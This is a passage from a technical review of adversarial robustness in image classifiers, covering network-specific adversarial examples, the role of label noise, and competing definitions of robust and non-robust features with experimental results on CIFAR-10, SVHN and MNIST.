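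Another option is to compare the feature with the correct label at the perturbed point, as in a measure of error that Pydi and Jog describe. Under this measure, a classifier that always gives the correct class has zero error at every radius. The pairing argument no longer applies either, because the midpoint between two images has its own correct label, and a classifier only needs to give that label. Both remedies require knowing the correct class of images that are not in the data set. The usual formula doesn't require this because it treats the class as fixed under perturbation.

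That assumption may fail even at the usual radius for photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with 74% robust accuracy at 8/255 and showed people the perturbed images that fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. They also fitted curves to results from networks of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, and used them to predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. If the estimate is right, a network that agreed with people on every attacked image would score about 90%, and scoring higher would mean giving some images labels that no longer fit them.

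## Which adversarial examples do the definitions not explain?

An adversarial example can fool a network without changing any pattern that predicts the label. Training can by chance leave a network with irregularities close to an image, and a perturbation can exploit these without affecting anything a second network has learned. The first network's output still counts as a useful non-robust feature, but this only restates that the network is accurate and vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues used the definitions to argue that the perturbation reverses a pattern that also helps to classify new images. That explanation is wrong for these examples.

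### Examples that fool only one network

Nakkiran showed in 2019 that such examples exist for ordinary image classifiers. The experiment used two sets of adversarial examples, both designed to make a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 predict a chosen wrong class. Nakkiran made one set with the usual attack, projected gradient descent, and made the other specific to that network. A newly trained ResNet-18 then classified both sets.

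Nakkiran also used both kinds of example to repeat the D_det experiment, which labels each perturbed image with the next class. The last two columns show how a network trained on these images did on the original test images, first with their true labels and then with labels shifted by one class.

| Adversarial examples | Fool the original network | Fool a new network | True labels after training | Shifted labels after training |
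|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Network-specific, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 radius 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Network-specific, ℓ2 radius 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The network-specific examples fooled the original network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one. A new network trained on them scored 2.5% on the true labels, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to predict the next class. One would expect this if the predictive patterns in each image, robust or not, still mostly indicated the original class.

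In the original 2019 D_det experiment, the network matched the true labels more often than the shifted ones, which suggested that it preferred non-robust features. In Nakkiran's version, which used ordinary ℓ∞ examples, the network matched the shifted labels more often. Nakkiran's attack took 10 steps instead of 100 and used a different norm, so the preference seems to depend on how the experimenter makes the examples.

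### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also constructed a classification problem that makes the source of the vulnerability easier to see. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all black (pixel values near −1) or all white (values near +1). Random noise shifts each pixel by up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

A linear classifier can solve this problem by adding up the pixels and taking the sign. Every pixel is at least 0.9 from zero, so an ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.9 cannot change the sign of any pixel or of the sum. Measured against the noisy labels, this feature has a usefulness of 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 under any such perturbation.

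Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

Part of this failure follows directly from fitting the wrong labels. Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 at each pixel. If the network has fitted the wrong label of one white training image, an adversary with a radius of 0.2 can turn any other white image into that one and get the wrong answer. The same holds for black images, so one fitted mistake of each colour makes a network vulnerable everywhere at 0.2. This argument does not explain the observed radius, which is twenty times smaller and must depend on how the network behaves between the training images.

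The same images and architecture produce a robust network after one pass and a fragile one later in training, so the vulnerability belongs to the trained model. Only brightness indicates an image's class, and a perturbation of 0.01 barely changes it. Nakkiran argues that under any reasonable definition based only on the data, these images have no non-robust features. They do have them under the 2019 definition, but only because practically every distribution does.

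Engstrom and colleagues point out that networks trained on the squares become vulnerable only with label noise or overfitting, and they take this as further evidence that the data set matters. Wrong labels are part of the data, but learning a wrong label doesn't help a network classify any other image, whereas learning a useful non-robust feature does.

### How wrong labels cause vulnerability

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove a general version of the argument about the squares. Suppose that k balls of radius r contain all the data, that each ball has the same probability, and that each contains inputs of only one class. If a share η of the training labels is wrong and there are at least

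(k/η) · ln(k/q)

training examples, then with probability 1 − q every ball contains a mislabelled example. Any classifier that fits all the labels can then be fooled on every input at radius 2r, whatever its architecture.

For the squares, k is 2, r is 0.1 and η is 0.1. With q = 0.001, the formula gives 20 × 7.6 = 152 training images. Nakkiran used 10,000, so a classifier that fit them all perfectly was practically certain to be vulnerable to perturbations of size 0.2.

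Real data sets also contain wrong labels, and Sanyal and colleagues found several in MNIST and CIFAR-10. To test their effect, they gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. If they used all 60,000 MNIST training images, 9,000 had random labels, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

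Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, remove the assumption about single-class balls. They prove that, for any data within a bounded region, every classifier that fits noisy labels is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs once the training set is large enough. For MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, this result requires more than 10⁵⁰⁰ images, whereas experiments show a strong effect with 50,000. They also prove that the requirement can't be much weaker in general, because on some distributions a classifier can fit a huge number of wrong labels and remain robust. The way networks learn must therefore make them far less robust than fitting noisy labels alone requires. In their experiments, errors by human labellers harmed robustness less than the same number of random errors.

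Sanyal and colleagues argue that removing every wrong label would not be enough to make a network robust, because ordinary training also favours simple boundaries between classes that pass too close to the data. They trained one network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its outputs into the dataset's broader groups. This network was more robust at every radius than one trained on the same images labelled only with the broad groups.

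*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that training can produce fragile networks even when the labels are clean. When the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, gradient-based training of a two-layer network leads to one that very small perturbations can fool, even though a much more robust two-layer network fits the same data. The same perturbation fools every network that training might reach. A perturbation can therefore fool many networks because they share a training method.

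Further training can also weaken a network that was already robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks at their most robust point with the same networks at the end of training. By the end, 10.21% of test images had lost their robustness under one training method and 7.32% under another, though the networks still recognised these images without a perturbation. The paper attributes the loss to fitting noise in the training set, which distorted the boundary around these images.

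### A partial cause

Engstrom and colleagues accept Nakkiran's examples and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least part of the vulnerability, so a network would still be open to attack even if every accidental flaw were removed. Nakkiran's results do not contradict this, because the ordinary adversarial examples in the same experiment transferred, and a new network trained on them learned something about the true classes.

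They also argue that the network-specific examples support their account of transfer. If a perturbation works on several networks because they all learned the same predictive pattern, then networks should learn that pattern from perturbations that transfer and nothing from those that don't. Ilyas and colleagues had tested this by training five architectures on a version of D_det made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this dataset. Nakkiran's network-specific examples fit the same trend, since they almost never transfer and networks learn almost nothing from them.

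This is reasonable evidence, but the agreement is partly to be expected, because an example that doesn't fool other networks is unlikely to contain much that another network of the same kind could learn from. The trend also doesn't show how often ordinary attacks exploit predictive patterns rather than accidental flaws.

### Measuring the change in predictive features

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to identify adversarial examples that do not work by adding or removing predictive features, which they call "adversarial bugs". For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same architecture and method but different random starting weights. They used the average output of these four networks to approximate what networks of this kind generally learn from the data.

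Their measure compares this average output before and after the perturbation:

score = (distance between the outputs for the original and perturbed images) / (typical distance between the outputs for unperturbed images of the same two classes).

The two classes are the original one and the one that the attacked network now predicts. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose a perturbation makes one network classify a cat as a dog and moves the average output of the other four by 0.04. If the average outputs for cats and dogs are typically 0.8 apart, the score is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely changed the other networks' average output, and a score of 1 means that it changed that output by as much as the typical difference between a real cat and a real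 dog. Dividing by the typical distance is necessary because more confident networks produce larger distances between any two classes.

The measure assumes that networks with different starting weights learn much the same predictive features. Earlier comparisons of convolutional networks support this, but it need not hold for every kind of model. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a counterexample using handwritten 3s and 7s, in which two central pixels were altered to have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model can, because the product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly. Changing whether the signs matched fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one. A perturbation can thus reverse a perfectly predictive pattern without transferring. This is less likely between models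 with identical architectures, but two training runs could still learn different patterns.

Crawford and colleagues first checked the measure by repeating Nakkiran's training experiment. Networks trained on network-specific examples reached 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with shifted labels, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained on ordinary examples.

Second, they applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255. The attacked network was trained with the same kinds of random change, so the features it learned from the data should survive them. 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label, compared with only 3.9% of the network-specific ones. Of the network-specific examples, 85.7% went back to the correct label.

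The contrast has another possible explanation. A perturbation that must fool one network without affecting others meets a stricter condition than an ordinary one, and that alone may make it more delicate.

### Which kind do ordinary attacks find?

Crawford and colleagues then scored the successful examples from an ordinary attack at several ℓ∞ radii. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the share of successful attacks with a score below each threshold.

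| Training and radius | Robust accuracy | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Standard, 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard, 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
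| Adversarial, 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial, 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

For the standard network, nearly two thirds of successful attacks at radius 1/255 score below 0.10, but almost none do at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting accidental flaws often takes a smaller perturbation than changing predictive features, and that a gradient-based attack tends to change predictive features instead once the radius is large enough.

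The flaws remain at 8/255, even though low scores are nearly absent there. At the same radius, Nakkiran's network-specific examples fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network 98.6% of the time. Both weaknesses are present, but the table shows only the one that the ordinary attack happens to exploit.

At 8/255, 36.6% of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network score below 0.10, compared with 0.2% for the standard network. The adversarially trained network's predictive features are harder to change, so accidental flaws account for a larger share of the attacks that succeed. Crawford and colleagues say that adversarial training also protects against these flaws at small radii. The results at 5/255 support this only modestly, since low-scoring examples fool the adversarially trained network on at most about 9% of all test images and the standard network on about 14%.

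The shares fall similarly on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. For a standard network, 34.7% of successful attacks score below 0.10 at 3/255, and 10.3% do at 8/255. Hardly any are purely network-specific, however, since the share below 0.01 never exceeds 0.4%.

No threshold separates the two kinds cleanly. At 1/255, the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that count as network-specific is 23%, 51% or 64%, depending on the threshold. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and even examples made to be network-specific may change some predictive features. They also warn that their assumption may fail for architectures and data sets where performance varies a lot between training runs.

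### Does sharpness-aware training make features more robust?

The measure helps to settle a disagreement about sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that perturbs the network's weights instead of its inputs. It looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even after the worst small change ν to them:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ν with ‖ν‖ ≤ r of L(x, y; θ + ν) ].

Sharpness-aware minimization was designed to improve standard accuracy, but Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that it also improves robustness. In one comparison, it raised robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255 from 3.4% to 25.4%, and standard accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training on ℓ2-bounded perturbations gave 57.5% robust accuracy but only 64.2% standard accuracy.

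They attribute the gain to more robust features and support this with the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong coordinate and many weak ones with mean η. Adversarial training at radius ε multiplies the weight of the strong coordinate, relative to the weak ones, by η/(η − ε), which is 1.5 when η = 0.03 and ε = 0.01. Sharpness-aware training multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔r², which is about 1.007 when r = 0.1. The effect of sharpness-aware training is in the right direction but too small to explain much of the experimental gain.

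Crawford and colleagues instead suggest that sharpness-aware training removes accidental flaws but leaves the features about as fragile as before. They found that network-specific examples lie in sharp, narrow dips of the loss, while the loss around ordinary adversarial examples is about as smooth as around natural images. On CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware training reduced the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255.

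They also estimated the smallest perturbation that changes the shared predictive features enough to fool each network. The ℓ∞ average was 0.013, or about 3/255, for both standard and sharpness-aware training, and 0.051, or 13/255, for adversarial training. The ℓ2 averages, in the same order, were 0.38, 0.38 and 1.61. If sharpness-aware training had made the features more robust, its averages should have been closer to those for adversarial training. On SVHN, the averages for sharpness-aware training were slightly lower than those for standard training.

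The SVHN results are also relevant to the claim that repairing accidental flaws would not end adversarial vulnerability. At 3/255, with sharpness-aware training, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and robust accuracy rose from 47.7% to 64.0%. At 8/255, 0.0% of successful attacks scored below 0.10, but the network's robust accuracy was only 8.3%.

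## What other definitions have been proposed, and what do they repair?

Each alternative changes one of four parts of the 2019 definitions: the correlation with the label, the average over inputs, the worst-case perturbation, or the assumption that usefulness does not depend on how a model learns. Not all were meant as repairs, and the earliest appeared a year before the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. Goh's mixed feature and Nakkiran's twin, both from earlier sections, are good test cases. The mixed feature is fragile only because it contains useless noise. The twin agrees with a robust feature on the data but takes wrong values at isolated points nearby.

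### Features whose values stay stable

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, call a function robust if an adversary can seldom change its value by much:

Pr[ some x′ within ε of x has |f(x′) − f(x)| ≥ c ] ≤ s.

This definition does not use labels. It also requires the feature to have a fixed variance over the data, because otherwise a constant function would satisfy it. The aim was to study a simpler problem than robust classification: whether a data set permits any stable, varying function.

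The overall brightness of a photograph might be very stable but unrelated to whether it shows a cat or a truck. It would then be robust under Garg and colleagues' definition, but not even useful under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. A feature can also be robustly useful under the second definition but not robust under the first. Suppose a feature equals the label on every input, and an adversary can raise y·f to 5 but cannot lower it below 0.9. Its robust usefulness is 0.9, but with c = 1 its value is unstable on every input.

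Garg and colleagues construct stable features by connecting every two data points that are within some distance T of each other. They assign each point a value so that connected points differ as little as possible while the variance stays fixed. The second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian gives these values. Suppose the data form two clusters, with points at most 4ε apart within a cluster and at least 10ε apart between clusters, and let T = 6ε. The graph then has two separate parts, and the feature takes one value on each. Moving every point by ε changes each distance by at most 2ε, so the two parts stay separate and the feature does not change.

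On MNIST, a linear classifier using 20 spectral features had higher accuracy than a small adversarially trained network when perturbations were large. However, Garg and colleagues computed the perturbations by attacking the network, because attacking the spectral features directly required too much computation. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might lower the classifier's accuracy, and that a stable feature isn't guaranteed to carry information about the label.

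Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, bring the label back by giving each feature two scores:

- predictiveness: the lowest average loss that any decoder g can reach when it predicts y from f(x)
- invariance: the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between f(x+δ) and f(x).

Lower is better for both, and f may be a list of numbers. Predictiveness avoids the problem with averages because the decoder can use f in any way. In the earlier example of the stamped photographs, the sign of the feature is right for only 1% of the pictures, but its four values identify the class perfectly. A decoder can learn this, so the feature gets the best possible score.

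However, the definition has no variance condition, so dividing f by 1,000 makes the invariance score 1,000 times better, and a decoder that multiplies by 1,000 keeps predictiveness the same. Zhang, Wu and Yang prove upper bounds on both scores for the features that their training method learns. In that theorem, the "distance" is the difference between two values of a contrastive loss, so a feature might change a lot without affecting the score.

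### Accuracy instead of correlation

Tsilivis and Kempe, in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, judge a feature by how often its sign matches the label. A feature is useful if it is more accurate than always guessing the more common label. It is useful and non-robust if its accuracy also falls to zero or nearly zero under the worst perturbation. Three features from earlier sections show how much difference these definitions make.

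| Feature | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Verdict of Ilyas and colleagues | Verdict by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped photographs, far apart | 1% | 1% | Useful and robust | Not useful |
| Very steep on 1% of inputs | 100% | 99% | Useful, non-robust | Useful and robust |
| Values ±1, robust error 60% | 95% | 40% | Useful, non-robust | Useful and robust |

The first two verdicts are improvements because a few extreme inputs no longer determine the outcome. The third is lenient because the adversary can make the feature wrong on most inputs.

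Leniency has another drawback. Under the 2019 definitions, a positively weighted sum of robust features is always robust, but this fails when robustness only means robust accuracy above zero. Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, both equal the label y on unperturbed data. On half of the inputs, the adversary can lower y·f₁ to −5 but y·f₂ only to 0.5, and on the other half the roles are reversed. Each feature then has 50% robust accuracy. If attacking one feature leaves the other at its original value, the adversary can lower y·(f₁ + f₂) to −4 on every input, so the sum has 0% robust accuracy.

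Tsilivis and Kempe also restrict which functions count as features. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on x′ changes a network's output for x. In an infinitely wide network trained in small steps, the kernel stays fixed during training, and one can write the final output as a weighted sum of kernel values between x and the training images. Let X be the training images, Y their labels, and v_i and λ_i the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the kernel matrix for X. The output is then the sum of the features

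f_i(x) = (1/λ_i) · (Θ(x, X)·v_i) · (v_i·Y),

one for each eigenvector. This helps with the charge that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. The list of features is finite and depends only on the architecture and the training data, so one cannot simply add Nakkiran's twin to it. Whether the list contains useful non-robust features is a question that an experiment can answer.

Tsilivis and Kempe found many of them among the first 100 features for CIFAR-10 cars and planes, and these looked random to people. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were recognisable. For example, one appeared to track the dominant colour and another horizontal edges. Networks learn the features with large eigenvalues first, which may explain why robustness falls as standard training continues. But the experiments used a single-step attack, which may overstate robust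 accuracy.

They then tried to make a robust classifier by keeping only the robust features, but could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness. Part of the reason may be that the addition rule fails. In finite networks the kernel changes during training, and it changes more under adversarial training, which altered the features and shifted weight towards those with the largest eigenvalues. Selecting from a standard network's features therefore cannot replace learning new ones.

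### Can a perturbation make the two classes look alike?

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study data in which coordinate x_i has mean μ_i in class +1 and −μ_i in class −1. They call the coordinate non-robust if |μ_i| ≤ ε. For a useful coordinate and an ℓ∞ adversary, this definition agrees with the 2019 definitions except when |μ_i| = ε.

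Comparing class means is enough to predict what a linear classifier will do in this setting, where the coordinates are independent within each class. Adversarial training is modeled as a game in which the adversary and the classifier take turns responding to each other. If a non-robust coordinate has a positive weight, the adversary pushes that coordinate's class means past each other, and the classifier then gives it a zero or negative weight. The weights may therefore never settle. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own move, every non-robust coordinate has zero weight.

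In a test with one strong coordinate that is right 70% of the time and many weak ones, alternating training gave 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Solving exactly for the worst perturbation gave 70% on both measures.

In an appendix, Balcan and colleagues offer an alternative that compares whole distributions. A coordinate is non-robust if some permitted perturbation brings its distributions in the two classes within a chosen distance c of each other:

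Dist( x_i + δ_i in class −1, x_i + δ_i in class +1 ) ≤ c.

They give two examples in which this disagrees with the comparison of means. In the first, the class means are 2.1ε apart, so the adversary cannot make them meet, but the perturbed distributions almost coincide. Let ε be 0.1 and suppose both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. After the attack, the means are only 0.01 apart, and the best classifier using this coordinate is right about 52% of the time. The coordinate's robust usefulness is still positive, at about 0.03, so Ilyas and colleagues would call it robust.

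In the second example, the coordinate x_i is 0 in class +1 and is −1 or 1 with equal probability in class −1. Both classes have mean 0, so the coordinate's usefulness is zero. The alternative definition still counts it as robust, because an adversary who can change it by at most 0.1 cannot make the classes overlap. The 2019 framework can also capture this information, but only by treating another function, such as the distance from zero, as the feature.

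If Dist is total variation, which measures how much two distributions fail to overlap, the smallest distance the adversary can achieve is essentially the unpaired share U from the theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues, applied to one coordinate. The alternative definition therefore measures how well any classifier could do under attack using only that coordinate. It still treats each coordinate separately. For example, when the label is the product of two independent ±1 coordinates, each coordinate has the same distribution in both classes and counts as non-robust, although their product is a robust feature. Whether a coordinate counts as robust also depends on the choice of Dist and c.

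### Information about the input

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, measure how much a representation g, which is a list of features, reveals about its input. The mutual information I(X; g(X)) is zero when the two are independent and grows as one becomes a better guide to the other. The vulnerability of g is the largest loss of information that an adversary can cause:

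RV(g) = sup over X′ of [ I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′)) ],

where X′ can be any version of the data in which no input has moved by more than ε. The representation is robust if its vulnerability is at most a chosen number τ.

This definition needs no labels, and rescaling g does not affect it. The definition of Garg and colleagues requires features to have a fixed variance, which prevents one from making a feature more robust by dividing it by a large constant. Zhu and colleagues object that the definition allows such rescaling, but this is true only of its probability formula without the variance requirement.

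Under attack, a feature can point to the wrong class and still keep most of its information about the input. Suppose a feature equals the label on every input, the classes are equally common, and the adversary can flip the feature's value on 60% of the inputs in each class. Its robust usefulness is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so it is non-robust under the 2019 definitions. For a feature with two values, mutual information with the input is the entropy of those values, which is 1 bit when they are equally common. Flipping 60% of the values in both classes leaves the split even, so it removes no information. The most damaging attack moves as many inputs as possible to the same value, which gives an 80–20 split and an entropy of 0.72 bits. The vulnerability is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, and the feature is robust for τ = 0.3.

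Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on any classifier that uses the representation. With k equally common classes, its robust accuracy is at most

(worst-case information + ln 2) / ln k,

with information measured in natural units. The most informative robust network in their CIFAR-10 tests had an estimated worst-case information of 1.08, which limits its robust accuracy to 77.0%. With no information at all, the formula still allows 30%, although guessing among ten classes gives only 10%. For two classes it allows 100%, so it places no limit on the kind of problem for which Ilyas and colleagues stated their definitions.

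The loss of information is also usually undefined for a feature that varies continuously and contains no random noise, because the feature's mutual information with the input is infinite. The values for trained networks are finite because they are estimated from finite samples, but they depend on the estimator. Zhu and colleagues also search for the worst case heuristically.

The definition nevertheless led to a workable training method. Zhu and colleagues trained one representation without labels to preserve information about unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, and another to preserve it under attack. They then trained a small classifier on each with standard training. The second representation gave higher robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (14.1% versus 0.2%) and higher standard accuracy (62.5% versus 58.8%). When they trained the small classifier adversarially instead, robust accuracy was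 15.1% with the first representation and 31.5% with the second. Adversarially training the whole network with labels gave a robust accuracy of 40.5%.

Eykholt and colleagues (2019) require a feature with discrete values to keep the same value under small perturbations. Pensia and colleagues (2020) use Fisher information, which measures average sensitivity to very small changes, so it does not capture the worst case at a given radius.

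### Most perturbations instead of the worst one

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count a classifier as wrong on an input only if more than a share q of random perturbations fool it:

Pr over δ[ C(x+δ) ≠ y ] > q.

For other losses, they replace the maximum over all perturbations with the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most q. An older and still milder option is to average the loss over random perturbations.

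Their definitions concern classifiers, but the same change is easy to make for features. One uses the value that y·f(x+δ) falls below with probability q instead of its lowest value. In the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of 10,000 weak coordinates has a worst-case usefulness of −0.949 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06. Uniform random noise within the same limit mostly cancels out, and only 1% of such perturbations lower the average by more than about 0.0008. With q = 1%, the feature's robust usefulness is therefore 0.92, close to its value without perturbation. If one instead averages over symmetric noise, no linear feature loses any usefulness at any radius.

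Under this approach, Nakkiran's twin also no longer counts as non-robust, because a random perturbation has no chance of landing exactly on one of the isolated points, and almost none of landing on one of the narrow bumps in the continuous version. But the approach doesn't exclude every artificial feature. If the data lie on a thin surface within the space of images, a function can equal a robust feature f on that surface and −f everywhere else. Almost every random perturbation leaves the surface, so this function is useful and non-robust even by the milder standard.

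Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Correct under at least 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Against most perturbations | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their method gave the best result for random perturbations while barely reducing standard accuracy, but it did not protect the network against an attacker. They also prove that, for two normally distributed classes in d dimensions, the drop in accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any q above 0, but does not shrink when q is 0. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument that worst-case training is too conservative. This may well be true for sensor noise, but the 2019 definitions were meant to explain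 adversarial examples, and a definition that ignores rare perturbations excludes most of them.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, replaced the adversary with ordinary image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. A unit P in a network is γ-robust to a corruption h if

E[ D( P(x), P(h(x)) ) ] < γ.

In the experiments, D is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in the image. A smaller γ means more robustness, whereas in the 2019 definition a larger γ does. The two definitions can give different results for a feature such as average brightness, because an adversary with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can change it by at most about 0.03, while fog might change it by ten times as much.

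Yang, Shi and colleagues found that the share of robust features in a ResNet-18 fell from layer to layer, under both noise and fog. They also kept only the more robust half of the units in the first stage, then only the less robust half, and trained a new linear classifier for each version. Corruption reduced accuracy less when they kept the more robust half. This supports a link between stable units and stable predictions, which the definition does not require. A unit with the same output for every image would count as perfectly robust. The formula also does not account for how much a unit normally varies, so some of the decline across layers might come from larger outputs in later layers.

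### Features that work for several ways of learning

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should help a model however it learns. They test four learning methods. Supervised learning uses labels, contrastive learning trains a network to represent altered versions of the same image similarly, masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise.

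A feature g in this framework turns one image into another, like a filter. For each method T, one trains a network on the filtered images, adds a linear classifier, and measures its accuracy. Relative usefulness is this accuracy divided by the accuracy that the same method achieves with the original images. The final score is the worst of the four:

usefulness(g) = min over T of [ accuracy_T(g) / accuracy_T(original images) ].

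They define robustness in the same way, using accuracy under attack. The printed formula takes a maximum over perturbations, but the worst case requires a minimum. In practice, they use whole data sets rather than isolating individual features. These data sets are rebuilt from the last layer of a supervised network, as in the 2019 experiments.

| Data set | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
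| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

These scores are ratios, so 0.791 means the worst method kept 79.1% of its usual accuracy. Supervised learning did much better with the non-robust sets, keeping 64.5% of its usual accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. The non-robust sets contain useful features by the 2019 definitions. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts that only supervised learning can exploit.

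The way they made the data sets could explain much of this result. They let images in the robust set change without limit, but kept changes in the non-robust set within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Each non-robust image therefore still looks like its random starting picture, and only a faint pattern matches its label. Supervised training favors learning that pattern because it predicts the label. The other three methods don't use labels until the linear classifier is added, so little in their training favors learning it.

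Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust sets from networks that had learned without labels. A contrastive network trained on the set extracted from another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On the same set, supervised learning reached 18.7%, the diffusion model 13.7% and masked-image modelling 10.1%, compared with 10% for guessing. The sets extracted from the diffusion and masked-image networks also worked best for the method that had produced them. So contrastive learning has useful non-robust features of its own, and different methods tend to rely on different features. When a method scores low on one extracted set, the original images may still contain non-robust features that are useful to it.

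This finding still limits the claim that shared non-robust features make attacks transfer. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between training methods. The attack's objective accounts for part of the difference. Perturbations designed to raise the full contrastive loss reduced a classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler objective, which moved the representation as far as possible from its original value, reduced accuracy to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss directly reduced it to 0.8%.

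Robust accuracy was low for every method. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, networks trained on a robust set extracted from a supervised network reached 3.5% with supervised learning, 2.7% with masked-image modelling and 0.2% with contrastive learning. When the robust set was extracted from a contrastive network, the lowest robust accuracy was 1.2%. Li and colleagues infer that robust features alone do not make a network robust.

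Supervised networks did better when the robust set came from a network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit. They had 18.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported under a weaker attack. Using random flips and crops during training raised robust accuracy at this radius from 8.2% to 19.5%. The same extracted images can therefore produce quite different levels of robustness, so it is hard to treat robust accuracy as a measurement of the features alone.

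### The definitions compared

The alternative definitions that judge a single feature by its worst perturbation do not solve Goh's problem of mixtures. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, an adversary can move the earlier mixed feature by about two standard deviations, which is enough to change its value, reverse its sign and make its two class distributions overlap. The mixed feature therefore fails these tests, as does a pooled feature made of fragile but informative directions.

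| Definition | What must survive, and under which change | Main repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | The feature's value, worst case | Separates stability from classification | The feature may be unrelated to the label |
| Zhang, Wu and Yang | The feature's value, worst case, with a separate score for prediction | Allows any decoder | Shrinking the feature improves its score |
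| Tsilivis and Kempe | Some correct signs, worst case | Extreme values cannot dominate, and the list of features is fixed | Very low robust accuracy can be enough |
| Balcan and colleagues, alternative version | A difference between class distributions, worst case | Detects differences in shape | Judges one coordinate at a time |
| Zhu and colleagues | Information about the input, worst case | Needs no labels and ignores scale | Usually undefined for continuous features |
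| Robey and colleagues | The correct class, most random perturbations | Ignores isolated points | Misses most adversarial examples |
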